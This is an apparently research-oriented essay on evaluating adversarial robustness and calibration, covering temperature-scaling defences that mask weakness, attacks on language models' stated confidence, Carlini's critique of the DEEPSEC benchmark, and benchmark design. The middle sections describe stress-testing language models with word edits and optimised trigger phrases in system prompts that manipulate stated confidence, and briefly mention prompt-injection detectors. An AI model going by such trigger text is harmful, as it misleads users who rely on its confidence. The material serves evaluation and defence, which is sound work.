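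Raina and colleagues also proposed a defence that uses a high temperature during training. This flattens the probabilities, and the model compensates by learning larger differences between its raw scores. At the normal temperature these differences produce extreme confidence, so the defence creates the same illusion of robustness that the paper describes. With a training temperature of 200, DeBERTa's accuracy under PWWS was 61.01% before recalibration and 31.49% after it. The same training at a temperature of 1 gave 21.36%, so about ten points of the forty-point gain remained after recalibration. On the full AGNews data, a training temperature of 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%.

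Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, included this defence in a large benchmark with a training temperature of 10. They used the default settings of TextAttack and describe no recalibration before the attacks. Their results for DeBERTa under TextFooler, on the same film reviews, differ sharply from the recalibrated ones:

| | Ordinary training | Training temperature 10 | Gain |
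|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin, no recalibration described | 9.94% | 47.84% | 37.90 points |
| Raina and colleagues, recalibrated | 18.79% | 23.23% | 4.44 points |

The two papers trained their models differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the 38 points probably don't reflect real robustness. Wang and Lin cite the warning about miscalibration but interpret it the opposite way, attributing the high accuracy to the defence having corrected overconfidence.

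Their benchmark has five metrics: clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, the attack's success rate, the relative drop in performance, and the average number of queries. None measures confidence. The first four come from counts of correct answers, so they repeat the same error if the search fails. The average number of queries rose from 101 to 180, which Wang and Lin count as a sign of robustness, but a search without a signal would also need more queries.

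They also propose a variant that adds half the entropy of the prediction to the training temperature. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. The variant's slightly higher accuracy of 49.44% is more likely due to chance than to such a small adjustment.

For images, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) similarly reports "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks after training at high temperatures. Such results need testing with rescaled scores before anyone relies on them.

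More recent work on text does look at confidence, though for different reasons. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to insert unauthorized instructions into a language model's input. Its fine-tuned DeBERTa was mildly overconfident and needed a temperature of about 2.02, which would lower a reported 98% to about 88%. This is far milder than the saturation in the experiments above. Recalibration roughly halved the ECE without changing how often the detector flagged harmless text, so overconfidence was not the cause of those false alarms.

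*JevAdvBench* (2026) tests models that make decisions and abstain when their confidence is low. It measures whether an attacker can make a correct decision wrong and whether the confidence threshold still works under attack. Traditional edits to the wording barely affect the model it studies. A saturated model could produce the same result, which is a good reason to report confidence scores alongside the result.

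For image defences that compress and reconstruct an input before classification, *Keep It Real* (2025) examines the loss around the input instead of the confidence. The standard deviation of the loss surface was 0.05 for the undefended classifier and above 0.31 for two defended versions, which suggests some gradient masking. This kind of check could also detect masking in a well-calibrated model. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, no single procedure yet covers all of deterministic models, randomised models, models that combine text with images, and agents.

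## Language models that state their confidence in words

A tester who has a text classifier's raw scores can calculate its confidence from them. A chat model's user usually sees only the text of its reply, so the simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for one. If the model replies "B, 90%", the 90% is its verbal confidence.

### Stated percentages and token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes one of them. For a multiple-choice question, a tester can look up the probabilities of the tokens "A" to "D" and rescale them so they add up to 1. The largest of the four is a confidence score much like a classifier's softmax output.

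The model writes the "90%" in the reply token by token, like the rest of the text, and does not take it from this calculation. It can therefore choose B with a token probability of 60% and then write "90%".

Outsiders can't see the token probabilities of many of the strongest models. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret for longer answers, because they measure how likely the exact wording is. If a model gives 50% to "Paris" and 45% to "It's Paris", it gives 95% to the same answer in total, but neither probability shows this on its own.

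### Attacks on the stated number

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence percentages that language models state. They mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with some tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. Each test used 200 questions from one of three datasets: MedMCQA (medical exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions), and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning).

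The model stated its confidence in four ways. In the first, it gave an answer and a percentage directly. In the second, it reasoned before giving them. In the third, it gave a percentage for every step of its reasoning, and these were combined using the geometric mean, so one doubtful step has a large effect. For example, steps at 90%, 90% and 30% give 62%. The fourth method averaged the percentages from three sampled replies, each with reasoning.

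Some of the attacks search for small edits, as the attacks on text classifiers do, but they edit the question or the instructions and keep an edit if the stated percentage falls. Other attacks add a trigger phrase to the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, so a single phrase affects every later question. These are averages over all datasets and ways of asking:

| Attack | Average fall in confidence | Questions with changed confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
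|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, both smaller models | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Synonyms, swaps and deletions, both smaller models | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Random trigger words, Llama-3-8B | 0.3 points | 57.7% | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Optimised trigger words, Llama-3-8B | 10.3 points | 66.2% | 55.9% | 62.4% |

The random trigger words, used as a control, change almost as many answers as the optimised ones, so most of the changed answers seem to come from Llama-3-8B's sensitivity to any strange text in its instructions. Optimising the trigger mainly lowers the stated confidence.

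Some of the changed answers may not be mistakes. If the attack deletes "dead" from "Can a dead battery power a torch?", the right answer changes too. Requiring the edited text to stay similar to the original doesn't rule this out.

Obadinma and Zhu also write that their attacks changed up to 100% of originally correct answers. In one case where the figure was 100%, Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering TruthfulQA questions, and the reported percentages fit only if it got seven of 200 right. Guessing would give about 50, and the same model got 126 right when it answered directly. The program that extracted the answers probably failed to read many of them, so this 100% figure is weak evidence of the attack's strength.

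### A calibration error that falls under attack

Obadinma and Zhu report accuracy only for a set of altered film reviews that other researchers had designed to cause wrong labels. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 labelled all the original reviews correctly, with an average confidence of 92.7%. On the altered reviews, its accuracy was 86.3% and its average confidence was 90.4%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 7.3 points to 4.1, even though the model made more mistakes.

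The other published figures put bounds on accuracy after the attacks on confidence. On StrategyQA, the percentages for GPT-4o correspond to 126 right answers and 74 wrong ones before the attack. The stronger of the two attacks changed 47 of the right answers and 53 of the wrong ones. Changing a wrong answer to a true-or-false question makes it right, so there were at most $126-47+53=132$ right answers afterwards, or 66.0%. The number would be lower if some replies contained no answer. Accuracy was at least 64.7%, because average confidence was 82.5%, the ECE was 0.178, and the ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

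The same calculation works for MedMCQA, except that changing a wrong answer to a four-option question may produce another wrong answer:

| GPT-4o under the stronger attack | StrategyQA, direct answer | MedMCQA, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 88.6% → 82.5% | 91.8% → 89.5% |
| Questions with lower confidence | 51.0% | 24.5% |
| Average fall on these questions | 12.0 points | 9.4 points |
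| Answers changed | 100 of 200 | 59 of 200 |
| Accuracy (calculated) | 63% → 65–66% | 82.5% → 67–72% |
| ECE | 0.259 → 0.178 | 0.097 → 0.229 |

The attack lowered confidence more on StrategyQA than on MedMCQA, but the ECE improved on StrategyQA. GPT-4o had been overconfident there by about 26 points, so the drop brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. On MedMCQA the ECE more than doubled. The additional wrong answers must have caused this increase, because the small fall in confidence alone would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

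Accuracy is just as misleading on StrategyQA. Half of the answers changed, but accuracy rose by only two or three points because the newly right answers only slightly outnumbered the newly wrong ones.

GPT-4o's ECE rose in 16 of the 24 combinations of dataset, attack and way of asking, and fell in the other 8. Before the attacks, its ECE ranged from 0.087 to 0.269, so the model was already badly calibrated in many of these tests.

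### Shifts that cancel

If a model is poorly calibrated before an attack, its ECE may not reflect large shifts in confidence. In an invented example, two models each answer ten questions and state 80% confidence every time. An attacker lowers this to 65% on five questions and raises it to 95% on the other five, without changing any answers.

| Invented example | Overconfident model | Calibrated model |
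|---|---|---|
| Right answers at 65% after the attack | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Right answers at 95% after the attack | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average confidence | 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% |
| ECE | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0 → 0.15 |
| Average size of the change per question | 15 points | 15 points |

Both models' average confidence stays the same because the rises and falls cancel. The calibrated model's ECE rises because one group is now underconfident and the other overconfident. In the overconfident model, confidence is above accuracy in both groups, so the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. The attack has not changed that difference, so the ECE stays the same even though the answers with the higher confidence are now less often right.

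Under the trigger attacks, rises and falls in confidence partly cancelled out. On StrategyQA, where confidence was averaged over three sampled replies per question, an optimised trigger changed Llama-3-8B's confidence on 89.0% of the questions but lowered the average across questions by only 0.2 points. If the model states whole percentages, any change in a question's three-reply average is at least a third of a point. If all the changes had been falls, the average across questions would have dropped by at least 0.3 points, so some must have been rises.

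Obadinma and Zhu also give the average change on the affected questions alone. In this test it is 0.3 points, because it keeps the signs and the changes cancel there too. A tester needs the average size of the change,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left|c_i'-c_i\right|,$$

where $c_i$ and $c_i'$ are the confidence in the answer to question $i$ before and after the attack. Sampling alone would also change many of these averages from run to run, so the tester should ask the unaltered questions twice and compare.

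The word-edit attacks keep an edit only if it lowers confidence, so there are few rises to cancel the falls. But the average still hides how unevenly the falls are spread across questions. GPT-4o's average fall of 6.1 points on StrategyQA came from falls of 12.0 points on half of the questions and no change on the rest.

When an attack changes the answer, the drop in the stated percentage can understate the loss of confidence in the original answer. If a reply goes from "true, 90%" to "false, 80%", the stated percentage falls by 10 points, but confidence in "true" falls by 70, because 80% for "false" leaves only 20% for "true". Obadinma and Zhu therefore ran a separate version of the swap-and-delete attack that had to preserve the answer. Stated confidence still fell by an average of 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.0 for GPT-3.5, so the attack evidently doesn't need to change answers to lower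 it. These drops are close to the combined average of 7.6 for the original attack.

### Models of 2026

A brief search found no replication of these attacks on models released in 2026. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) comes closest, with attacks on models that read images as well as text. Small changes to an image shifted the model's confidence without changing its answer, as in the calibration attacks on image classifiers. On benchmarks with short answers, no measure of confidence from inside or outside the model stayed both informative and reliable. The attacker needed full access to the model and a separate search for each item, and the perturbations didn't work on other models.

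*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports tests of current models without an attacker. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median ECEs between 0.066 and 0.075 for their stated confidence, lower than any of GPT-4o's values before the attacks, though the tasks were different. If these models are as well calibrated on other tasks, an attack that shifts confidence in both directions should be easier to see in their ECE than in GPT-4o's.

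A model's stated confidence won't help much if it is almost the same for every answer. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers between 90% and 100%. Expected calibration error (ECE) with ten groups would place these answers in one group, where rises and falls in confidence cancel out. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy. But its average confidence was only 8.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which gives little help in finding the mistakes.

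Even harmless changes to a prompt can alter the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that rewording the request for a confidence score affects the score more than rewording the request for an answer does. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than larger ones.

### Whether a stated percentage is a probability

ECE treats "90%" as a claim that nine out of ten such answers are right. Obadinma and Zhu's instructions to the models support this reading, because they define 80% as a 20% chance of being wrong. Users are likely to understand it the same way, and some will use it to decide which answers to check.

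*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores stated percentages as probabilities, using the Brier score. For a single answer with stated confidence $c$, the penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2,$$

which is lowest at $c=p$, so exaggerating never helps. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model did not have the best calibration, and several models did worse than a calibrated program that guessed at random.

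Exaggerated confidence can incur a large penalty. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time. Their average squared error is $0.7\times 0.07^2+0.3\times 0.93^2\approx 0.263$, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have received if every stated probability had been 50%.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues the opposite, that a stated confidence is only more generated text. On this view, the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they do. Obadinma and Zhu report some evidence for this view, that the percentages in phrases such as "90% sure" in online conversations tend to be high, much like those in the models' replies.

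They also found that a sentence in the prompt could largely determine the model's stated confidence. When they added "I'm 50% confident" to the questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from about 95% to 53%, a much larger drop than the optimised attacks caused. The average was 32% when the sentence said 25%, and 75% when it said 75%. Fewer than 8% of the right answers changed in any of these tests.

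The confidence that Llama-3-8B stated with its direct answers on StrategyQA is even harder to interpret as a probability. It averaged about 43%, although 65% of the answers were right. On a true-or-false question, confidence below 50% implies that the other answer is more likely. The model's token probabilities for the same answers averaged 92%, far above its accuracy. Under the typo attack, stated confidence fell to 20% while the token probabilities rose to 96%. The model may sometimes have given the probability that the statement was true, in which case "false, 0%" would express certainty. If so, part of the apparent fall in confidence would only reflect more answers changing to "false".

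A model's stated confidence can be informative even when it is miscalibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, stated probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as a measure taken from the model's internal state, with an AUC of 76% for both. But the stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the internal measure.

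A tester can partly correct the scale by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this for four models, and their ECEs fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The stated confidence also helped predict when the models declined to answer, even after the researchers accounted for another confidence measure. This suggests that the percentages were informative, which a low ECE alone wouldn't prove.

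If a product shows users percentages, testers should score them as probabilities without correcting them, because users will act on the numbers they see. If the operator corrects the scale, testers should use the corrected numbers, with a correction curve fitted before the attack. A curve fitted to the attacked answers could hide the attack's effect. For example, it could map Llama-3-8B's stated confidence of 20% back to the model's actual accuracy and give a low ECE, even though the percentage the user saw had fallen by more than half.

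## DEEPSEC: a benchmark with many metrics and weak attacks

Any measurement of robustness under attack depends on the attack that produced the inputs. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built *DEEPSEC*, a platform that combines 16 attacks and 13 defences for image classifiers, with ten metrics for attacks and five for defences. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019) replied in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that most of them had 0% robustness against the best attacks known at the time.

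### Five metrics without an attacker

DEEPSEC's attack metrics include the share of images that an attack makes the model misclassify and the average size of the change. Its five defence metrics compare a model with and without the defence, on ordinary test images:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| CAV | Accuracy with the defence minus accuracy without it |
| CRR | Share of images that only the defended model gets right |
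| CSR | Share of images that only the undefended model gets right |
| CCV | Average absolute change in the probability of the true label, over images that both models get right |
| COS | Average difference between the two models' full lists of probabilities, over the same images |

COS stands for "classification output stability", although a higher value means less stability. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two lists are identical.

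Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and a defence corrects 20 of its errors but causes 70 new ones. Then CRR is 2%, CSR is 7%, and CAV is −5 points. If the defence only raises the temperature, those three metrics stay at zero while CCV and COS increase.

These metrics are useful for measuring how much a defence harms a model's performance on ordinary images. But they don't involve any attacked images, so the strength of DEEPSEC's attacks doesn't affect them. DEEPSEC's evidence that the defences work comes from their accuracy on attacked images.

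### Attacks made on a different model

According to DEEPSEC's instructions, the user trains undefended models, generates adversarial examples on them, then prepares the defended models and tests them on the stored examples. This is oblivious evaluation, which Zheng and colleagues may also have used for T-ADD. Ling and colleagues described the setting as white-box, but the attacker had full access only to the undefended model.

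In the GitHub discussion *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, Carlini (2019) compared this to designing a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only because the new order broke compatibility.

Results from Guo, Bao and colleagues give an idea of how much difference the target of the attack can make. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with PGD examples made on another network, an Inception-V3, and with direct attacks. PAT is PGD adversarial training:

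| Accuracy | Clean | Transferred PGD | Direct PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.4% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 78.7% | 77.1% | 35.1% | 34.5% |

The transferred examples lower PAT's accuracy by 1.6 points, and the direct attack lowers it by 43.6. Transferred examples are also misleading on ImageNet, where they make the defence look harmful. The undefended network keeps 70.6% accuracy against them and the PAT network only 26.6%, but AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of both networks to almost zero.

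Plain accuracy would have exposed the problem, but only under a second attack computed on the defended model. Adding more metrics on the same transferred images would not have helped.

The owner of the DEEPSEC repository replied to Carlini on GitHub on behalf of the paper's authors. The owner pointed out that the paper states near the start that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and argued that an adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill and that nobody can prove a particular one is the best. Users can attack most of the defended models directly by replacing the model file.

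The argument about skill is correct, and it is one reason why robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound. But it doesn't justify leaving out direct attacks altogether. Running standard PGD on a defended model takes no special skill, and it takes little work if replacing one file is enough, though defences without useful gradients would need more. Carlini accepted that the paper disclosed the setting but wanted the restriction stated in the abstract, the conclusion and every general claim. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

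### Faulty attacks and a faulty defence

DEEPSEC's attacks were also weaker than they should have been on the undefended models. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step as large as the whole budget, and BIM is a version with many small steps. JSMA changes a limited number of pixels. Carlini compared DEEPSEC's success rates with other results:

| Attack | Success in DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere |
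|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66%, with Carlini's code on the same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, with the official code |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier work |

DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training also differed from the original. It mixed clean images into training, used a smaller network than the method requires, and ran for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These differences may explain why DEEPSEC ranked it below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

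Comparing the ordinary success rate with published values was enough to find these faults. Testing the same attack with several budgets provides another check. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can make every change that a budget of 0.2 allows, so a larger budget should never reduce success, but it did in one of DEEPSEC's tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In a draft of the critique, Carlini attributed this to FGSM. FGSM covers the whole distance in one step, using the gradient at the original image, which can be a poor guide far from that image.

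DEEPSEC's attack budgets were another problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey. With 0.6, the attacker can set every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to produce a faint copy of a different image. DEEPSEC used budgets this large in some tests, and budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, where about 0.03 is usual. Readers could have used DEEPSEC's own measure of the average change to see that some images might no longer match their labels.

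### Averaging over attacks

DEEPSEC summarises each defence by its average accuracy over the attacks. Suppose defence A keeps 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 0% against the tenth, and defence B keeps 60% against all ten:

| | Attacks 1 to 9 | Attack 10 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Defence B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A's average is well above B's, but an attacker who can choose will use attack 10, and A will get every image wrong. The average also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. Ten more attacks that leave A at 90% would raise its average to 85.5% without making A any safer.

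A defence called NAT had DEEPSEC's best average on CIFAR-10. Carlini points out that earlier work with stronger attacks had found NAT less accurate than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues under every distortion measure.

Averaging would distort a calibration metric in the same way. An ECE of 0.05 under nine attacks and 0.90 under the tenth averages 0.135, which looks tolerable. DEEPSEC's table already listed the results for each attack, so its readers needed the lowest accuracy for each defence more than another metric. Taking the worst result across attacks for each image can give an even lower accuracy.

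The average also mixes attacks that use different norms, so it describes an attacker who chooses attacks in a way no real attacker would. Carlini calculates that this attacker picks the $\ell_\infty$ norm with a probability of 50%, $\ell_2$ with 45% and $\ell_0$, which counts changed pixels, with 5%. The attacker then picks a random attack of that type, and a robustness of 60% in DEEPSEC means that the attack fails 60% of the time.

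Taking the minimum accuracy across attacks makes sense only if the attacks share the same limits. Some attacks have no budget and search for the smallest change that alters the label. They always succeed eventually, so the meaningful result is the size of the change. Guo and colleagues list an attack called BA that leaves every CIFAR-10 network at 0.0% accuracy, with or without a defence. If this is the boundary attack in its usual form, without a budget, the zeros mean little, and a minimum over the whole table would make all the networks look equally bad.

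Worst-case accuracy separates good defences from poor ones when all face the same perturbation budget. In another GitHub discussion, Carlini (2019) cites accuracies of roughly 45% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 9% for PixelDefend, both on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

### Missing variance and missing images

DEEPSEC doesn't report how much its results vary from run to run. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If another attack varies as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

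$$6.8\times\sqrt2\approx 9.6 \text{ points.}$$

The success rates of two attacks would then have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, but DEEPSEC's rates for BIM and PGD differ by only 7. Chance doesn't explain the weak FGSM results, though, because the 66% from Carlini's code is almost five standard deviations above the average.

Ten metrics from a single run are ten numbers without error bars. To estimate the variation, the tester has to repeat the run.

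DEEPSEC also compared percentages that referred to different sets of images. Two of its attacks, LLC and ILLC, push an image towards the label that the model considers least likely. LLC takes one step and ILLC takes many, so ILLC should be stronger. But DEEPSEC tested the defences only on examples that had already fooled the undefended model. These are the results for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

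| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Examples that fooled the undefended model | 134 | 1,000 |
| Share of these that fooled the defended model | 39% | 16.3% |
| Number that fooled the defended model | about 52 | 163 |

ILLC produced three times as many known errors as LLC, even though LLC looks more than twice as effective by percentage. DEEPSEC didn't test the other 866 LLC examples on the defended model. Giving the number of images next to each percentage would have made the problem obvious.

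An extra metric did reveal one of the faults that Carlini discusses in the draft. DEEPSEC also tested detectors of adversarial examples, and Ling and colleagues tried to adjust them all to the same false alarm rate. They reported each detector's false alarm rate alongside its detection rate, so readers could see that the false alarm rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. The detection rates were therefore not comparable.

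### The framework with 23 metrics

Guo and colleagues cite DEEPSEC and adopt its five defence metrics. They also make direct attacks on the defended networks, which is a much more important improvement than the additional metrics. They count 23 metrics, although their overview table has 24 rows:

| Group | Rows | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3 | How much of the neurons' range the test images activate |
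| Imperceptibility | 3 | How large or visible the changes to the images are |
| Clean performance | 1 | Accuracy without an attack |
| Performance under attack | 5 | Accuracy and confidence on attacked images |
| Corruption | 3 | Errors caused by blur, snow and similar damage |
| Effect of the defence | 4 | DEEPSEC's five metrics, with CRR and CSR in one row |
| Structure | 5 | Distance to the decision boundary and sensitivity to noise |

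Some of these metrics can be calculated from others. CAV always equals CRR minus CSR. The "relative" corruption error is the corruption error minus the error on clean images, so it adds no information to those two. Two of the coverage metrics count neurons with unusually high outputs, and one of them also counts neurons with unusually low outputs. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the six attacks rank in the same order on both.

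The confidence metrics also overlap. For the $m$ attacks that succeed, Guo and colleagues define the average confidence in the wrong class (ACAC) and in the true class (ACTC) as

$$\mathrm{ACAC}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_k p_k(\tilde x_i),\qquad \mathrm{ACTC}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_{y_i}(\tilde x_i),$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked image. A related metric, noise tolerance estimation (NTE), is the average lead of the wrong class over the next most probable class. Probabilities add up to 1, so

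$$\mathrm{ACTC}\le 1-\mathrm{ACAC},\qquad 2\,\mathrm{ACAC}-1\le\mathrm{NTE}\le\mathrm{ACAC}-\mathrm{ACTC}.$$

If ACAC is 0.95, ACTC can't exceed 0.05 and NTE must lie between 0.90 and 0.95, so the three metrics measure nearly the same thing. Guo and colleagues describe PAT as vulnerable because it has high confidence in wrong classes and low confidence in true ones, but the first implies the second.

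At lower confidence the metrics can differ. If ACAC is 0.45, ACTC can be anywhere from 0 to 0.45. An ACTC near 0.45 means that the attacks only just succeeded, and an ACTC near 0 means that the true class was no longer close to being predicted.

All three averages leave out failed attacks. A model that makes ten errors at 95% confidence has a higher ACAC than one that makes 600 at 90%, so ACAC needs to be reported with the number of errors. ACAC also depends on when the attack stops. If it stops as soon as the label changes, the wrong class will be only slightly ahead, and the model will seem less prone to confident errors than it is.

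Corruption errors are more likely to add information, because they don't depend on an attacker. Guo and colleagues find that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, resists attacks well on small images but is vulnerable to corruption. Imperceptibility metrics help check the test, but they provide little information about the model if the tester fixes the budget. For example, under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget, the average distortion is 1.9% for all five CIFAR-10 networks.

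Neuron coverage doesn't follow attack strength, so it isn't a reliable way to recognise a weak attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, direct PGD and a black-box attack called NAttack both reduce accuracy to 0.0%, but one of the coverage metrics is 27.8% for PGD and 6.9% for NAttack.

### When a stricter metric is wrong too

Guo and colleagues conclude that defences with high accuracy under attack can be weak on stricter metrics. For example, on CIFAR-10, TRADES has a slightly higher accuracy than PAT under AutoAttack (35.5% compared with 34.5%) but a smaller empirical boundary distance (EBD), at 9.0 compared with 9.3. They call TRADES the most robust defence, although AWP has a higher accuracy in their table, at 50.3%, and the largest boundary distance.

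To measure EBD, they move each image in a set of random directions until the label changes, take the shortest of these distances, and average over the images. A second version, EBD-2, counts the small steps that a gradient attack needs to change the label. On ImageNet the two versions disagree sharply. ALP is another form of adversarial training:

| ImageNet network | AutoAttack accuracy | EBD | EBD-2 |
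|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| PAT | 0.2% | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| TRADES | 0.1% | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| ALP | 0.0% | 45.2 | 3.0 |

ALP is the most robust network in the table by EBD, and the undefended network comes second. But ALP's EBD-2 value means that an attacker needs only about three steps of 0.0005 to change its answer, a total change of less than half a level on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale.

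Random directions are a poor substitute for an attack because an image has so many pixels. If the decision boundary were flat, reaching it by moving in a typical random direction in an image with 150,000 pixel values would take about $\sqrt{150{,}000}\approx 387$ times the shortest distance. That factor would be similar for every network, so it wouldn't change their ranking. But real boundaries curve, and a network can be stable in most directions and very fragile in a few.

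EBD-2 adds information here because accuracy is close to zero for all four networks and doesn't distinguish them. TRADES withstands about 20 steps, several times as many as the others. EBD-2 adds less on CIFAR-10, where it ranks the five networks almost exactly as AutoAttack does.

ALP would also have done well in an oblivious evaluation. Its accuracy is 56.2% on clean ImageNet images and still 55.7% on PGD examples made on Inception-V3. If a report had given this accuracy together with EBD, two quite different metrics would have supported the defence. But both would have measured how ALP responds to changes that nobody had designed against it, and an attack on ALP itself reduced its accuracy to 0%.

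## How to design a benchmark with several metrics

DEEPSEC's fifteen metrics could not make up for attacks that were too weak. A better benchmark starts with the decision people will make using the model's output, because that determines what counts as an error and what an attacker would want. The tester can then choose attacks, check that they work, and leave tables and rankings until the end.

### Before the first attack

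If a ship uses bearings to avoid a collision and has a safety margin of 100 m at a distance of 1 km, an error matters only if it exceeds about 5.7°, so that should be the tolerance. An antenna whose beam reaches 2° to either side needs a tolerance of 2°.

The confidence threshold can come from the costs. Suppose a system accepts confident answers and passes the rest to a person, who always gets them right. A check by that person costs 1 and an accepted error costs $k$. Accepting an answer that is right with probability $p$ costs $(1-p)k$ on average, so accepting pays if

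$$(1-p)\,k\le 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ge 1-\frac1k .$$

If avoiding one error is worth ten checks, the confidence threshold for skipping a check is 90%. This rule works only if confidence is calibrated. The tester applies the same threshold to attacked inputs, even though calibration may fail there, because the deployed system will use that threshold too.

The perturbation budget should reflect what an attacker can change and be small enough that the right answer stays the same. One main budget is enough for the headline results, and the checks described below use several smaller and larger ones.

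The tester has to fix these values before seeing any results, since they could otherwise pick the threshold at which a favoured model looks best. *VisualMontage* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that read images, fixes its confidence threshold in advance and states that it counts confident attack successes as a share of all inputs. Suppose 2 of 100 attacks succeed against one model, both with high confidence, and 40 of 100 succeed against another, 20 of them with high confidence. As a share of successful attacks, the figures are 100% and 50%, so the first model looks worse even though it resists more attacks. As a share of all inputs, they are 2% and 20%.

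A benchmark also needs a rule for missing values. In *VisualMontage*, a successful attack without a usable confidence score counts as a success but not as a confident one. Missing scores could therefore lower a model's share of confident errors, so the table should report how many are missing.

The tester should store one row for each clean input and one for each combination of input and attack. Each row should contain the true answer, the model's answer, the size of the error, whether the answer counts as correct, and the model's confidence. Anyone can then recalculate the results for a different tolerance or threshold, which published averages don't allow. For example, the published averages for the calibration attacks on CIFAR-100 give only a lower limit on the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

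### One attack for each metric

Each metric needs an attack that tries to make that metric worse:

| Metric | What the attack increases |
|---|---|
| RMSE | Distance between the estimate and the truth |
| Tolerance accuracy | Lead of the best answer outside the tolerance over the best one inside it |
| Share of confident errors | Highest probability of any wrong answer |
| Calibration error | Confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones, with the labels fixed |
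| NLL | $-\log p_y$, which for a classifier is the usual cross-entropy |

If a direction finder picks an angle from a grid, its estimate jumps from one angle to the next, so the angle error has no useful gradient. The tester can instead run separate attacks towards several distant angles and keep the largest error.

Every attack should run through the complete system, including any step that cleans or transforms the input. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, did this for detectors of AI-generated images. Online platforms resize and compress images, which could destroy a carefully chosen perturbation, so the attack minimises the average loss over such transformations $t$:

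$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb E_t\left[\,L\left(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y_{\text{target}}\right)\right].$$

The target here is the label "real". If a classifier's outputs are saturated, the tester also has to recalibrate the classifier before the attack, as with the text classifiers.

Several attacks on the same input raise the question of which result to use. The average over attacks was one of DEEPSEC's mistakes. Choosing the single most damaging attack is better, but it can still miss most of the damage. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends attack bundling, which takes the worst result for each input first and averages afterwards:

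| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Both attacks bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Input 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

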